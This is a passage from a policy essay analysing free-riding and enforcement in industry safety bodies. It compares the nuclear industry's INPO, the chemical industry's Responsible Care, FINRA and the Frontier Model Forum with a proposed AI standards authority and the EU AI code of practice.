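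Both industries also had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone can't explain why INPO was stricter. A shared reputation gives members a reason to police each other, but mainly over harm that the public will notice. King and Lenox argue that a chemical association can defend its members' reputation by changing how people see pollution instead of reducing it. In the nuclear industry, advertising would not have made the public forget a second meltdown. Developers in an AI safety body might press each other to prevent dramatic accidents but care much less about harm that is gradual or hard to trace.

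Inspection seems more important, but its value depends on what the inspectors look at. Before 2005, Responsible Care's members judged themselves, and afterwards auditors certified their management systems. INPO's teams watched how each plant ran and returned to see whether it had improved. A utility would have found it hard to remain a member in name only while a dozen or more experienced engineers spent two weeks at its plant.

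INPO and the distributors' association could also count on outside pressure, because utilities faced their regulator and insurer, and distributors faced the manufacturers whose products they sold. Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing a free-riding minority to follow the code. The expulsion experiments described earlier also support this. Close inspection and outside pressure are therefore the most likely reasons it was so hard to remain a member while doing little, but a few cases that differ in many ways can't show how much each contributed. The expulsions show only that companies could not refuse inspection and remain members, and there is no evidence on whether the distributors' audits reduced pollution or accidents.

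Nuclear utilities also competed with each other less than chemical companies did. In the 1980s most electric utilities were regional monopolies with prices set by state regulators. A utility could lend engineers to another company and show it a plant's weaknesses without losing customers to it. It could also usually recover the cost of safety work through its prices. Chemical companies had to worry about both their secrets and their costs, as AI developers do. There may be as few leading AI developers as there were nuclear utilities, but they risk much more by letting each other's experts in. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but they would lack the practical knowledge that employees of other utilities brought to INPO's teams.

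Frontier developers also have no regulator that, like the NRC, can withdraw a licence. A law requiring them to join the safety body would be one substitute. An insurer that refused to cover non-members would be another, but only if developers needed the insurance and could not easily get it elsewhere.

### Secrecy and the credit for safer reactors

INPO does not publish its evaluations or ratings. Its defenders argue that people at a plant speak more openly about mistakes if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Utilities might also press INPO to soften its criticisms if the public could read them. But secrecy also means that people living near a reactor can't find out when the industry's own experts consider it badly run. INPO criticized Peach Bottom privately for years without solving the problem.

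A public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The ruling let INPO share information with the regulator without making it public, but it also meant outsiders had to trust both organisations to act on that information.

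Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate, because its ratings are not published. Researchers could test Responsible Care because every large chemical plant had to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged. They have no similar non-members to compare with INPO's members, because every utility with a reactor joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join such programmes at the same time, which makes it difficult to identify what a programme achieved.

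American reactors became more reliable after 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns, but INPO was only one of several possible reasons. The NRC introduced many new requirements after Three Mile Island and wanted the same improvements as INPO. The utilities had also seen how much money a single accident could cost, and they had more electricity to sell whenever a plant avoided an unplanned shutdown. Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement. His account of how it changed managers' behaviour is persuasive, but interviews and case histories can't show how safe the plants would have become under the NRC alone.

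INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, but INPO had not caught it in its evaluations, nor had the NRC in its inspections. Both had overlooked the same warning signs, so the two layers of oversight gave less protection than they seemed to.

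INPO could provide better evidence by letting independent researchers study its old ratings in confidence. The researchers could compare plants that had similar records with the NRC but different ratings from INPO, and check whether the lower-rated plants later improved faster. The comparison would not show what would have happened without INPO, but it would help separate the effect of a bad rating from that of a visit by the regulator.

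## One class of member with entry conditions: the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of their most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined later. Like INPO, the Forum has few members, all in a single class, but it does not list inspections or ratings among its activities.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the non-profit identifies good safety practices, supports research, and helps companies, governments and outside experts share information. It focuses on severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or launch a major cyberattack. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board with one seat for each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six company representatives, most of whom work in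 policy or public affairs. They presumably have less power to reassign engineers than the chief executives who met to compare INPO's ratings.

### What each member pays

The Frontier Model Forum collected $2 million in membership dues between July 2023 and June 2024, according to the copy of its tax return in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*. In May 2024 it listed only its four founders as members, so each probably paid $500,000. Revenue rose to $3 million the next year, which is again $500,000 each for six members. Members therefore seem to pay equal dues, and to pay more than the $350,000 to $370,000 the Agentic AI Foundation charges for its top tier.

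Any company that can train a frontier model can afford $500,000 a year, so a member would be unlikely to leave for lack of money. The dues also pay for very little compared with what members' own safety teams can do. The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year and did not hire its first employee after Meserole until March 2024. Its work depends mostly on the experts and information that members provide.

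The founders also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants that began in late 2023. The other donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025.

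The annual report doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters. This is a visible difference in what members of the same class have given, but it is weak evidence of free-riding because both companies joined after the fund started.

### The conditions for joining

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set out these conditions in 2024:

| Condition | What a company must show or promise | What the wording leaves open |
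|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | It can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Whether a member that falls behind must leave |
| Published guidelines | It admits publicly that frontier models pose risks, and discloses how it evaluates and reduces them | How strict the guidelines must be |
| Safety reviews | It assesses models throughout their life, and a review may delay or suspend deployment | Whether a review has ever done so |
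| Outside research | It supports independent studies and evaluations by third parties | How much money or access it must give |
| Contribution | It will take part in workshops and activities, and support the Forum financially for at least three years | How much staff time or information it must supply |

The 2025 annual report repeats the main headings but not the three-year minimum, so that term may have changed.

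For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be almost a year behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum chose this broad definition to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

These conditions reduce adverse selection, since a company that refuses to publish any safety guidelines can't join. But a developer could satisfy the condition on safety reviews with a review board that approves everything, which is the same weakness that Responsible Care's audits have.

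The founders may not have had to meet the same criteria, because the tax return describes them and the application process as being for new members. If the three-year commitment applied to the founders from 2023, it ended in 2026, while Amazon and Meta would have to stay until at least 2027. All six companies were still members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to a US House subcommittee.

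### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability might be a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A threat might be a group trying to break into a developer's systems, and a capability of concern might be a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

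Only members receive this information, but they do not have to supply any. Meserole calls the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement" that all six companies are party to.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses. It also separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. If telling a competitor about a near miss triggered a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would probably share fewer of them.

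By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had used the material to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The update doesn't give the number of reports, name the companies that sent them or identify any safeguards that changed as a result. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret because publishing it would help attackers, but that is no reason to withhold the number of reports.

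Members have a stronger motive to share when they lose money by staying silent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. According to an anonymous source, US officials estimate that this costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. Meserole treats distillation as a safety problem too, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Still, cooperation against copying is weak evidence that members would also report an embarrassing flaw in their own models.

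### What companies outside the Forum receive

The Forum produces some things for everyone and keeps others for its members. It also supports work that is too dangerous to publish but available to outsiders who have a good reason to see it.

| Output | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Reports on safety frameworks, security, model testing and biological risk | Anyone |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus research | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
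| Warnings under the 2025 agreement | Members |
| A board seat | Members |

The AI Safety Fund paid for the virology test. It also funded a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which are awaiting a review of whether releasing them would reveal dangerous information. Access in these cases depends on who can be trusted with the material, whereas in a typical consortium it depends on who has paid. In a brief on biological safety tests, the Forum similarly separates results for the public from those for trusted experts and those a developer should keep private.

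Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have a stake in this work but are not members of the Forum. xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI controls and audits in September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Mistral and Cohere signed an international declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Some of the four may not meet the Forum's definition of a frontier developer, and it is unclear whether any of them applied.

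A developer outside the Forum can use its reports on capability tests and safety thresholds to write its own rules, which saves research time and $500,000 a year. This counts as free-riding if the developer could have contributed. But it harms the members less than outsiders did with 10BASE-T, where companies that skipped the committee could compete with those that had written the standard. The Forum loses a possible contribution, but it wants outsiders to read its reports. If xAI adopts a better test for biological risks, the Forum's members benefit from a lower chance of an accident that damages the whole industry.

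The same reasoning applies to the Forum's plan to try sharing warnings voluntarily with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. This could prevent accidents, and new participants might supply warnings too. But it would remove one of the few private benefits of membership, and the MS-ISAC's experience suggests that companies used to free warnings may not want to pay later. The Forum could instead ask outside participants to contribute information and charge them no dues, since the information is worth more to the members than another $500,000.

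### Low effort inside a single class

The Forum has no cheaper tier, so a member that wants to contribute less can either leave or keep paying full dues and do less work. The single class therefore protects the Forum's budget but doesn't ensure that members share the work. If Amazon sent one junior employee to meetings while Google sent ten experienced researchers, each would still have a board seat and the same access to warnings.

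A company could gain by staying silent under the information-sharing agreement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a member that writes up a vulnerability loses 4 points in engineers' time and embarrassment, and each of the other five members gains 3 points from the report. If all six file one report, each gains 15 and loses 4, for a net gain of 11. If one member files nothing, it still receives the other five reports and nets 15, while the others net 8 each. If nobody files, they all get nothing.

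If the Forum gave warnings only to members that had recently filed one, a member would gain nothing by staying silent, netting 0 instead of 11. But members might file trivial reports to keep their access, and the Forum has warned about this kind of low-value material. The rule could also keep an urgent warning from a silent member. The Forum could reduce both problems by having its staff judge whether each report was useful and by exempting urgent warnings from the rule.

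With only six members, informal pressure may discourage some free-riding. Researchers who exchange jailbreaks regularly will notice if one company never sends any. But if reports go to all the members, a company can't punish a rival that shares nothing without also withholding its own findings from the four others.

People outside the Forum would probably not notice an inactive member. Researchers could find the inactive members of 3GPP because its meeting documents name the supporters of each project. The Forum's annual report names one representative per company and says that the members take part, but gives no figures for each member's attendance, staff time or warnings. A company could have stopped contributing a year ago without any change in the published record. This could soon matter more, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The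 Information. They could move their best people there while still paying the Forum's dues.

The Forum could publish how evenly its members contribute without naming them. For example, it might report that the two most active companies supplied 80% of the warnings and that another supplied none. Publishing the names would be more useful to the public but could discourage honest reporting, because the company that reported the most flaws might look the least safe. An independent reviewer could see the names in private and tell the board when a member had contributed nothing for a year.

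Such a record would still leave out cooperation outside the Forum. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. A company that does little inside the Forum might be contributing elsewhere, so a low count should lead to questions before anyone accuses it of free-riding.

### What competition law allows

Antitrust law may be one reason the Forum asks its members for so few joint commitments. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses four ways that cooperation between AI developers could raise legal concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Warnings about jailbreaks should be fairly safe legally if the companies leave out prices, customers and release plans. An agreement to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous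 is riskier, because it looks more like a restriction on output.

The Forum's entry conditions require each company to have its own process that may delay a release, so the companies don't have to decide together when to stop. This is easier to defend in court than a joint decision, but it leaves a cautious developer exposed to competition from less cautious ones.

The law is also uncertain. Until 2024 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Legal fees were about a fifth of the Forum's spending in its first year. Meserole told Congress in 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share, especially about adversarial distillation.

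Legal caution makes free-riding harder to identify, because a company that wants to keep its findings to itself can say that its lawyers advised against sharing. That excuse would be much weaker if the government confirmed that members could exchange a certain kind of warning without legal risk and the company still sent none.

Excluding a competitor carries a different risk, that of legal action, as a lawsuit over antivirus testing shows. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) includes both companies that sell antivirus products and laboratories that test them. In May 2018 it adopted a standard for how laboratories run tests. NSS Labs, a testing company and AMTSO member, sued AMTSO and three of the sellers, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It claimed that the sellers could use the standard to refuse tests by laboratories that didn't follow it, which would amount to a group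 boycott.

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Delimatsis, Kanevskaia and Verghese, 2019) reports that AMTSO admitted having more sellers than testing companies among its members. A decision needed the support of half of each group, whereas standards bodies typically require at least 70% of all members. In a hypothetical AMTSO with 50 sellers and 10 testing companies, 30 votes could pass a standard, but a 70% rule would require 42. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019, expressing doubts about how AMTSO balanced its members' interests and urging the court to examine how the organisation worked.

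NSS Labs argued that the alleged boycott was illegal in itself and that the standard would also fail the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. These were allegations, so the case is better evidence of what an excluded company can claim than of what a court would accept. The Forum's members are all developers. If they wrote a compulsory safety test and used it to shut out a competitor, the competitor could make a similar complaint.

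The Forum's present reports carry less legal risk than a rule that removed inactive members would, because companies can ignore the reports. To reduce that risk, the Forum could publish the required contribution in advance, apply it equally to founders and newcomers, and let an independent panel hear appeals. These steps would resemble the openness, balance of interests and due process expected of standards organisations under US law. They wouldn't guarantee that the Forum won a lawsuit, but they would make it harder to argue that the members had removed a rival for commercial reasons.

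Competitors have abused such bodies before. Delimatsis and colleagues describe a European cartel of insulated pipe makers for district heating that used a private standards body to delay technology that would have lowered prices. The companies also agreed not to supply a competitor that had won a large contract in Germany, and the European Commission fined them. An AI safety test that failed only a cheaper rival's models would raise suspicions of similar abuse, even if the models were dangerous.

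## Compulsory membership: FINRA and the AI standards authority planned on its model

An American stockbroker that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) normally has to stop trading, whereas a company can leave the Frontier Model Forum and continue selling AI models. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities, and resolves disputes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build an AI standards body on this model, but so far no law requires AI companies to join, as one does for brokers.

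### How FINRA keeps brokers in

Federal law forbids most brokers to trade securities unless they belong to a registered association, and in practice FINRA is the only one. For a broker, the private benefit of membership is the right to stay in business, which is worth far more than the dues.

FINRA charges each firm a yearly fee based on its gross revenue, plus fees for its licensed staff and trading. A firm can't lower its bill by choosing a lighter class of membership. It also can't easily become a member in name only, because FINRA's staff examine every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. The staff can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can suspend or bar anyone who refuses.

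FINRA can also fine its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more. A fine of that size might not deter an AI developer. Suppose that skipping a set of safety tests saves a developer $20 million and that inspectors catch one such case in four. A developer that cares only about money will run the tests if the fine exceeds $80 million. Expulsion is a much heavier threat where membership is compulsory, because it ends the firm's business. FINRA usually expels only a few of its roughly 3,000 members a year.

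The SEC supervises FINRA by approving its rules, inspecting it, and hearing appeals from firms it has punished. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court.

### The brokers that stayed outside until 1983

The Maloney Act of 1938 let the securities industry form associations under SEC supervision, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered the following year. Membership was voluntary, but the act permitted an access rule under which NASD members gave non-members no better price than they gave the public. If a new share sold to the public at $10 and members could buy it from the underwriter at $9.70, a member would earn 30 cents on each share it resold and a non-member would earn nothing. Firms that dealt in new issues therefore had good reason to join, though a firm that sold only its own mutual fund lost much less by staying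 out.

In 1964 Congress gave the SEC the power to regulate these outsiders directly, although an SEC study had recommended compulsory membership the year before. Under the SECO programme, short for "SEC only", the SEC set qualifying examinations for the firms' staff, wrote conduct rules, inspected the firms and charged them fees. Congress abolished the programme in 1983, and the remaining SECO firms had to join NASD unless they traded only on an exchange they belonged to. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

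The reasons usually given for the 1983 change are administrative. The SEC kept separate rules, examinations and inspectors for a small minority of brokers, while NASD did the same work for everyone else. The SEC wanted to use those staff elsewhere. Supporters also wanted all brokers to meet the same standards. Free-riding doesn't seem to have been one of the reasons.

That complaint would have been only partly fair. SECO firms gained from the public confidence that NASD's policing helped to create but paid NASD nothing for it. However, they paid fees to the SEC and submitted to its inspections, so they were still regulated. The 1983 change is therefore weak evidence that free-riding makes compulsion necessary, and better evidence that a government may eventually decide to stop paying for a public alternative to an industry body.

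A gap that survived the change looks more like free-riding. The SEC had exempted some members of stock exchanges from joining the association, mainly to accommodate floor traders. High-speed trading firms later used the exemption to trade large volumes away from those exchanges, in markets that FINRA monitored, without paying its membership fees. When the SEC narrowed the exemption in 2023, it again argued mostly that similar firms should face similar oversight, and less that they should share costs fairly.

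### Criticisms of FINRA and its replies

Critics often say that an industry body goes easy on its own industry. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to NASD and then FINRA for many years, and their examiners missed his fraud, as the SEC's did. FINRA answered that he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside its authority. But its own 2009 review found that its staff had missed warning signs of both his fraud and Allen Stanford's, and FINRA set up an office to detect fraud. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found work at another firm. FINRA has since adopted a rule that lets it require firms with many such brokers to set money aside.

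Small brokers complain about the cost of compliance, and the number of member firms has fallen from about 5,000 in 2007 to a little over 3,000. However, FINRA's fees rise with revenue, and its board reserves three seats for small firms. Regulation is only one possible cause of the decline. Mergers and the 2008 financial crisis removed many firms, and some brokers gave up their registration to work as investment advisers, who answer to the SEC or a state and need not join FINRA. Even under compulsory membership, then, a firm can do something similar to moving to a cheaper tier by changing its business until the duty no longer applies to it. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a model just below the threshold for testing, or by using it only internally.

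Other critics object that a private organisation can put a company out of business. FINRA responds that the SEC supervises it. When the broker Alpine Securities sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling makes quick expulsion harder, but it also protects members from competitors that might want them expelled.

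### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information reported the plan for the Authority and its intended launch by early 2027.

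*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, adds that besides setting standards and certifying auditors, the Authority would support outside testers who examine models before release, and would define what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. Such definitions could make free-riding easier to detect, because a developer that has promised "appropriate" tests can otherwise claim that almost anything fulfils the promise.

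The companies had not settled whether the Authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concerns in the industry that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to test increasingly complex systems. Some members of the working group wanted to supplement CAISI's tests. If the Authority used only outside testers, it would need less money but would depend on their work.

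The working group was also discussing who might run the body. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026). If appointed, he would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models.

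The three companies first wanted a public-private body under federal supervision. The White House drafted an executive order, but according to Stan it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government did more.

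That request gives a large opponent something close to a veto, just as requiring every firm to sign would. As long as Meta refuses, the industry has no consensus and the government has a reason to wait.

Meta says that no central body, public or private, should govern AI and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. This would work well if a company bore all the losses from its own accidents, but a cyberattack by one developer's agents harms other organisations and may also lead the public and the government to distrust every developer. Meta's leaders may disagree about the danger. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, called for urgent progress in safety and security, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He did not endorse the Authority.

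By early December 2026 none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch. Meanwhile, on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories of its voluntary accord, including Meta, would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will therefore probably choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any. If the Authority later rejects one, any member using that auditor will have to switch or dispute the Authority's standards.

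### Which of FINRA's features the plan has

The table compares FINRA with the plan as press reports described it in September.

| FINRA's feature | In the plan? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to join | Lacks | No law requires it, and membership rules are undecided |
| Public regulator above the body | Lacks | The companies went ahead without federal oversight |
| Common rules of conduct | Has | Standards for testing and incident reports |
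| Licensing of professionals | Partly has | Would certify auditors, but not the developers' own staff |
| Fees scaled to income | Open | Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money |
| Examinations by the body's own staff | Open | The working group is debating whether to test models itself |
| Power to demand records | Open | No rule reported |
| Fines and expulsion | Open | No enforcement powers set out |
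| Appeal to an outside authority | Open | Without a public regulator, the body would need independent arbitrators |
| Board seats for outsiders and small firms | Open | Possible chairs come from outside the three companies |

The plan resembles FINRA mainly in its tasks. It has none of the features that keep a reluctant broker in FINRA, although the companies could write some of them into its by-laws. Members could agree by contract to inspections, fines and arbitration, but a member that disliked a fine could resign. The largest fine the Authority could collect would therefore be roughly what membership was worth to the company. A developer that gained $30 million a year from membership, through reputation and access to tests, would be unlikely to pay an $80 million fine to stay for another year.

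Fees are perhaps the easiest feature to copy. Suppose the Authority needs $100 million a year and its four members have annual AI revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. A fee of 0.1% of that revenue would cost them $60 million, $30 million, $9 million and $1 million. Equal shares of $25 million would take 2.5% of the smallest member's revenue and about 0.04% of the largest's.

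A fee on revenue would still collect little from some of the developers that need the most testing. A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it, but testing that model thoroughly costs as much as testing one that is sold. The Authority would also have to decide how much of Google's income comes from AI. A fee for each test would better match the amount of testing done, but it would be a heavier burden for small developers.

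### Substitutes for a legal duty

Before 1983, NASD kept many brokers as members by denying outsiders the members' price. AI developers could try something similar by giving one another better terms for their models or data. But an act of Congress allowed NASD's rule, and without one, a joint refusal to deal with outsiders would invite the antitrust claims discussed earlier. A law permitting certain access rules would be a smaller step than one requiring everyone to join, and the experience of 1938 suggests it could attract many members.

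Individual customers could also press developers to join by requiring the Authority's certificate in their contracts for AI systems. A government department could do this, as might a bank or hospital worried about liability. This would put little pressure on a developer that sells mostly to the public or gives its model away. A large buyer might also drop the requirement if the best model came from a company outside the Authority.

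An insurer could refuse to cover developers that do not belong to the standards authority, as the nuclear utilities' insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. Lawsuits may make such cover more valuable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. However, the richest developers could go without insurance and pay for most accidents themselves, so the requirement would put the most pressure on smaller companies. Insurance would pay for only part of the damage from an accident too large for any insurer to cover in full.

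Cloud access has the same weakness. A company that rents out computing power could refuse to run untested models, which would quickly stop a developer with no machines of its own. But Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have their own data centres and could ignore the refusal. Google sells cloud computing and is also a founder of the Authority, so a competitor that lost its access would suspect a commercial motive. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run it.

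Legal recognition would reach more developers than private pressure could. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would require independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to examine frontier laboratories periodically. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Such a law would make evaluation compulsory without requiring anyone to join the Authority. The Authority would gain most if the department accepted its certificate as proof that an evaluator was competent.

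Under the draft, developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator might still write a lenient report in the hope of being hired again the next year. A standards body that certified evaluators could check for this by repeating some of their tests. Those checks would be useful to every developer, including non-members, so the body would need to charge evaluators a fee to avoid leaving its members to pay the whole cost.

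A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker. Both parties have shown interest in compulsory rules, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Other countries may act sooner. Australia said in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents, with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It has not yet said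 which companies the duty will cover. A developer could also leave the Australian market, though leaving the United States would be much harder.

Existing consumer law can also compel companies, but in a more limited way. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break the public promises in the White House accord. The same could apply to promises the Authority's members make. This would help against companies that join in name only, but not against those that make no promises. It might make staying out more attractive, since only signatories would risk a penalty.

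### Who the conditions would shut out

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails. In his post accusing the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Some people in the industry similarly fear that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights.

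Part of this fear is about cost. A $5 million test would take 10% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might therefore support an expensive test even if a cheaper one found the same dangers. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce this problem, as would exempting models well below the frontier.

Lower fees wouldn't solve another problem for open-weight developers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't reliably watch for misuse or withdraw the model after an accident, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. A rule requiring every member to monitor its users would therefore exclude open-weight models by definition. The Authority could instead require tests of what people can do with the weights after removing the safeguards. Some open models might fail these tests, but they would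 fail because of a danger the testers had measured.

Despite these concerns, not every developer outside the Authority is a victim of exclusion. According to 李, the companies did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, although those developers' models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Meta can easily afford to take part. If it used the Authority's tests and gained from a safer industry while paying nothing towards either, it would fit the definition of a free rider much better than Cohere would. It could still be contributing through the Frontier Model Forum, of which it is a member.

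Free-riding would become more profitable if the Authority also restricted its members' work. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on model capability, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their systems better. Besides saving the cost of tests, an outsider could ignore these limits and take its competitors' customers while they waited. Members would then have much stronger reasons to want membership made compulsory, and an excluded company would have stronger reasons to suspect their motives.

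ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should inform the rules but not write them alone, and that a government authority should ultimately set the standards. This would address much of Gomez's complaint, because a small developer could take its objections to a public body instead of to its competitors. It would also reduce free-riding if the rules applied to every developer above the threshold.

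The SECO programme suggests a way to make testing compulsory without requiring membership. A law could require every frontier developer to pass the same tests but let it choose whether the Authority or CAISI ran them, at the same price. Cohere would not have to submit its models to a body that its competitors control, and Meta could not save money by staying out of the Authority. The government would have to fund enough testers of its own to offer that choice, and keep funding them even if people objected, as in 1983, that the industry body was already doing the same work.

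## How much AI developers sign: the EU code of practice and the voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act already makes some safety work compulsory, and it binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. In the United States, developers have made several promises to the government that are not legally binding. A developer can choose a less demanding tier by signing only part of the code, or by signing a lighter pledge instead of a heavier one.

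### The three chapters of the EU code

The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it over about a year, with comments from developers, academics and campaign groups.

| Chapter | Who has to comply with the matching part of the Act | Main duties in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones | Describe the model on a standard form and give information to regulators and to companies that build on it |
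| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Adopt a copyright policy, respect website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting data, and handle complaints |
| Safety and security | Only providers of models with "systemic risk" | Write a risk framework, test models, protect their weights, normally admit outside evaluators, and report serious incidents |

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The code's safety chapter is by far the most demanding for these developers. For example, they must report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.

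In August 2025 the Commission listed about two dozen companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small companies whose models fell well below the threshold for the safety chapter. That chapter places no burden on such a company until it trains a far larger model, so the number of full signatures is a poor measure of how many developers accepted a burden.

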